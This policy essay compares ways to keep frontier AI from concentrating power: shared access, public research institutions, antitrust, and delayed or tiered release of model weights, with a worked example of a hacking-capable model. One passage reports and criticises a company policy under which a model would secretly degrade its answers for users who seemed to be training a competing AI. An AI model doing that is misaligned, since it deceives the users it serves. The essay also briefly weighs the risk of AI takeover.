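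Sharing access among several people makes it harder to plan a coup in secret, but each additional person adds a risk of misuse. Suppose a leader is planning a coup and each person with access has a 50% chance of keeping quiet about it. If five people decide independently, the chance that they all keep quiet is about 3%. Five officials appointed by the same president would offer less protection because their decisions wouldn't be independent. Suppose each person also has a 2% chance per year of misusing the access or letting a criminal use it. The chance of at least one such failure in a year is about 10% with five people and 64% with fifty. A handful of independent people is therefore much better than one, but adding dozens more brings little extra protection against a coup.

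But access alone may not be enough, because the company would still have far more computing power. If a legislature's experts reach the model through the company's servers, the company could cut them off in a crisis, when they need it. They would be safer with a legal right to access and computers the company doesn't control. A judge would rarely need to run a hacking model personally, but might need an independent expert who can.

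Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. It puts more hope in the ones a leader can't remove alone, such as contract terms built into the technology. It also thinks some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity.

### Public research institutions

Auditors and legislators also need experts who understand frontier AI, and most of those experts work for the companies. In June 2026, Asawa and Gonzalez argued in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that open weights versus trusting a few private labs is a false choice. They propose non-profit institutions that work at the frontier, train researchers and policymakers, and advise governments.

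These institutions wouldn't have to publish everything. The two academics compare them to the patent system, which gives inventors temporary protection in return for explaining their inventions, and to drug approval, where outsiders check a company's claims. Labs would let trusted researchers examine a model's inner workings, but couldn't choose the researchers, decide what they could study or withdraw access at will.

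They also argue that somewhat weaker open models are not enough, because such models avoid the safety problem but leave the most powerful technology with the same companies.

Konwinski proposed a similar "research commons" on 2 July, with frontier-scale compute and money from governments, philanthropists and companies. He commented on a draft of the June essay, so the two proposals aren't independent. As an example of what happens without a commons, he cites an Anthropic policy that could secretly make a model's answers worse if the user seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained, but he objects that the company thought the decision was its to make.

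Konwinski's model is the internet, which people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee kept open to anyone who wanted to build on it. But sending a message over an open protocol is cheap, whereas training a frontier model costs billions of dollars by his estimate. He accepts that a commons won't match the largest labs' budgets, and hopes that having less money will push researchers towards ideas the labs overlook.

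A rough calculation suggests that a public institution could at least get close to the frontier. On the assumptions used earlier, DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 280,000 chip-days to train. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that training run would cost about $20 million. A run on the scale of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 would cost around $140 million. Failed experiments and salaries could make the total several times higher, but a government could still afford it. A commons might therefore understand frontier models well enough to advise a regulator, even if it never built the best one.

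Funding would also be its main weakness. Asawa and Gonzalez point out that some of today's labs began with similar ideals, then added for-profit arms because research was expensive. They want governments, companies and philanthropists to guarantee funding permanently. But one government can rarely bind the next, and a president who disliked an institution's advice could cut its budget. An endowment paid at the start, or several countries sharing the cost, would make such cuts harder.

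The institution would also have to decide whether to publish its own best models. Publishing them would require a waiting period or tiers, as it would for other developers, while withholding them would make the institution another gatekeeper, though the public could hold its board to account.

### Antitrust and public ownership

Governments could use competition law against the companies that own the infrastructure. They could first block mergers that join different parts of the industry. Nvidia's agreed purchase of Hugging Face, for instance, would put the main seller of AI chips in charge of the main site for sharing open models. Governments could then require companies that own both data centres and AI models to separate them, or at least to rent computing power to competitors on the same terms they give themselves. Forethought suggests discouraging AI companies from designing their own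 chips and encouraging separate companies to adapt models and sell access to them.

Konwinski compares AI to railways, telecommunications and electricity, and governments have tried all of these measures in those industries. An 1887 law required American railways to publish their rates and charge similar customers the same price. A government could set similar rules for computing, or own data centres itself and rent them to universities, libraries and start-ups at published prices.

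Breaking up a company takes a long time. The US government sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974, and the break-up took effect in 1984. An AI company could greatly extend its lead in that time. Blocking a merger is quicker, so competition law is probably better at preventing new concentration than at reversing existing concentration.

Competition law can also conflict with safety. Splitting one lab into three might reduce its power but leave three companies racing each other, and antitrust law could stop them from agreeing to slow down. Legislators could exempt agreements that are supervised by a public body and don't fix prices, but large companies would have a reason to stretch the exemption.

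Public ownership moves power from companies to the state. That helps a start-up that can't get chips from a competitor, but it could also help a president who wants to control who uses AI. Ownership by many cities, states or universities would be safer than ownership by one ministry. Local public ownership has a precedent in the many American towns that own their electricity companies.

### How the designs compare

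| Design | Concentration it reduces | Who decides | If open models caught up completely | Could a determined leader undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Market dominance, once the weights are public | The law, if the period is fixed; otherwise whoever certifies the defences | The waiting period becomes the new lag, or an indefinite ban | Not for published weights; easily for future ones |
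| Tiers | Market dominance, for ordinary uses | Developers, safety institutes or regulators, depending on the framework | The best open models reach the top tier and have to close | Yes, by moving the thresholds or replacing the regulators |
| Shared access | Seizure of power from within | Several people and institutions, if they have legal rights | It matters less for the models themselves, but compute and unreleased models still need watching | Harder if courts or several parties can block the change |
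| Public institutions | Companies' monopoly on expertise, and some market dominance | Their boards and funders | Researchers get better models to study, but keep their need for chips | Yes, by cutting off money or chips |
| Antitrust and public ownership | Market dominance | Competition authorities, courts and public owners | Control of chips matters more than control of models | Slowly for a break-up; quickly if one government owns the data centres |

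None of these designs does much about a foreign authoritarian government that gets far ahead in AI. Tiers might keep some dangerous weights from its army, but they wouldn't stop it from training its own models. Someone who, like Amodei, fears this outcome most would still want chip controls with any of these designs.

The designs that limit market dominance do little to prevent a coup, and shared access does little to lower a hospital's bills. A government could fairly easily combine shared access with a waiting period, because shared access applies before the weights are public and the waiting period determines when they become public.

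### A model that is dangerous at hacking but not at biology

Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 January. Tests show that it can build serious cyberattacks, even for people with little experience, but gives beginners no significant help with making biological viruses. It finds 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. A hundred of them are in old equipment that no longer gets updates. Defenders repair half of the remaining flaws each month.

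Under Ngo's proposal with a six-month wait, software companies could use the model immediately and anyone could download it in July. By then about 114 flaws would remain, nearly all of them in the old equipment. If the company waited only two weeks, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, about 740 would remain. Waiting another six months would eliminate almost none of the last 114 unless someone replaced the equipment.

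Marks's version has no July deadline, so the old equipment could delay the release for years. The certifier would have to decide whether 100 unrepaired flaws were acceptable, and the equipment's owners would have little reason to repair them quickly. His evaluators would also worry that the model might become dangerous in biology if somebody combined it with a better closed model released in the autumn.

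The tiered frameworks would treat the model differently. If its hacking ability put it in the yellow zone, Tse and colleagues would let selected defenders use it first and might allow the developer to publish the weights once defences had improved. If it had crossed one of their red lines for hacking, they would suspend the release and reassess it later. Toh and Jain set a model's tier by its highest score, so they would put this one in Tier 3 even though it is harmless in biology. Their scores don't account for society's defences, so repairing the 900 flaws wouldn't lower its tier unless the regulators changed their criteria. *Beyond the Binary* would let approved researchers download the model and let others use it in a protected environment.

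Forethought would first give a model's hacking abilities to people who protect critical systems, particularly in AI companies and the armed forces. Several people would check that these defenders repaired the flaws they found instead of saving them for an attack. Ordinary customers could use the model with its hacking abilities blocked. More defenders would get those abilities later, but nobody outside the company would get the weights. An executive would no longer be the only person with access. However, the armed forces would be among the first to get a powerful hacking tool, which is a risk because some generals have staged coups. The plan therefore depends on somebody outside the armed forces watching how they use it.

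A model with the opposite results would be much harder to release, because six months of repairs wouldn't make anyone immune to a virus.

### Openness advocates: the greatest power stays closed

Openness advocates can object that a tiered system restricts access where it matters most. People can download models that write emails and translate letters, while a few companies keep the ones that could change who governs a country. As AI improves, more of its capabilities will be above the threshold. Both *Beyond the Binary* and Toh and Jain acknowledge that their plans could lead to this.

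Supporters of tiers can reply that people don't need the weights of a frontier model to benefit from it. Several companies can sell access, and auditors, legislators and public institutions can use whatever is too dangerous to sell. Publishing the weights wouldn't equalise power, because the companies would still have far more chips.

The reply works if the law guarantees that access, but not if the company or a minister can withdraw it, because outsiders could then lose frontier AI for displeasing either one. A government that closes the top tier without creating rights to shared access adopts the safety advocates' remedy without protecting against its main side effect.

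### Safety advocates: dangerous abilities still spread

Safety advocates, by contrast, object that a waiting period ends with everyone able to download the model, whether or not the defences worked. Ngo, who proposed such a period, expects attack to outpace defence in the long run, because people can make computers more secure but human bodies will remain about as vulnerable as they are now. He worries less about terrorists than about a state such as North Korea becoming able to kill billions. Such a state could also steal a model from one of the many institutions allowed to use it.

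Sharing carries less risk than this suggests, because a company can suspend someone who misuses its servers. The waiting period is harder to justify. Marks's version avoids the problem by never releasing a model without a defence, but that makes it a ban on the most dangerous models. The best argument for a fixed period is that similar weights will probably come out somewhere anyway, so the time is better spent preparing. This argument is convincing while Chinese developers are a few months behind, but less so if they also start holding back their best models.

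Some safety advocates think open release could be worth many deaths. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that publishing models that significantly help amateurs would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. It also argues that open models speed up safety research and make the public more aware of AI, which could reduce the risk of AI taking over and killing most or all of humanity. If a takeover would kill 8 billion people, lowering its yearly probability by one in 80,000 would save as many lives in expectation as the releases would take. The people killed by the releases would not have agreed to this exchange. The comparison also depends almost entirely on guesses, because nobody can measure a change that small or be sure that open models wouldn't raise the risk instead.

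A government could allow delayed release of a model's weights when defenders can prevent most of the harm beforehand, as they often can by patching software. It could keep the weights closed when defenders can't, as with models that could help someone make a biological virus. Independent auditors could still use the closed models. Safety advocates would have to accept that criminals will eventually get good hacking tools, and openness advocates would have to accept that some weights may never be released.
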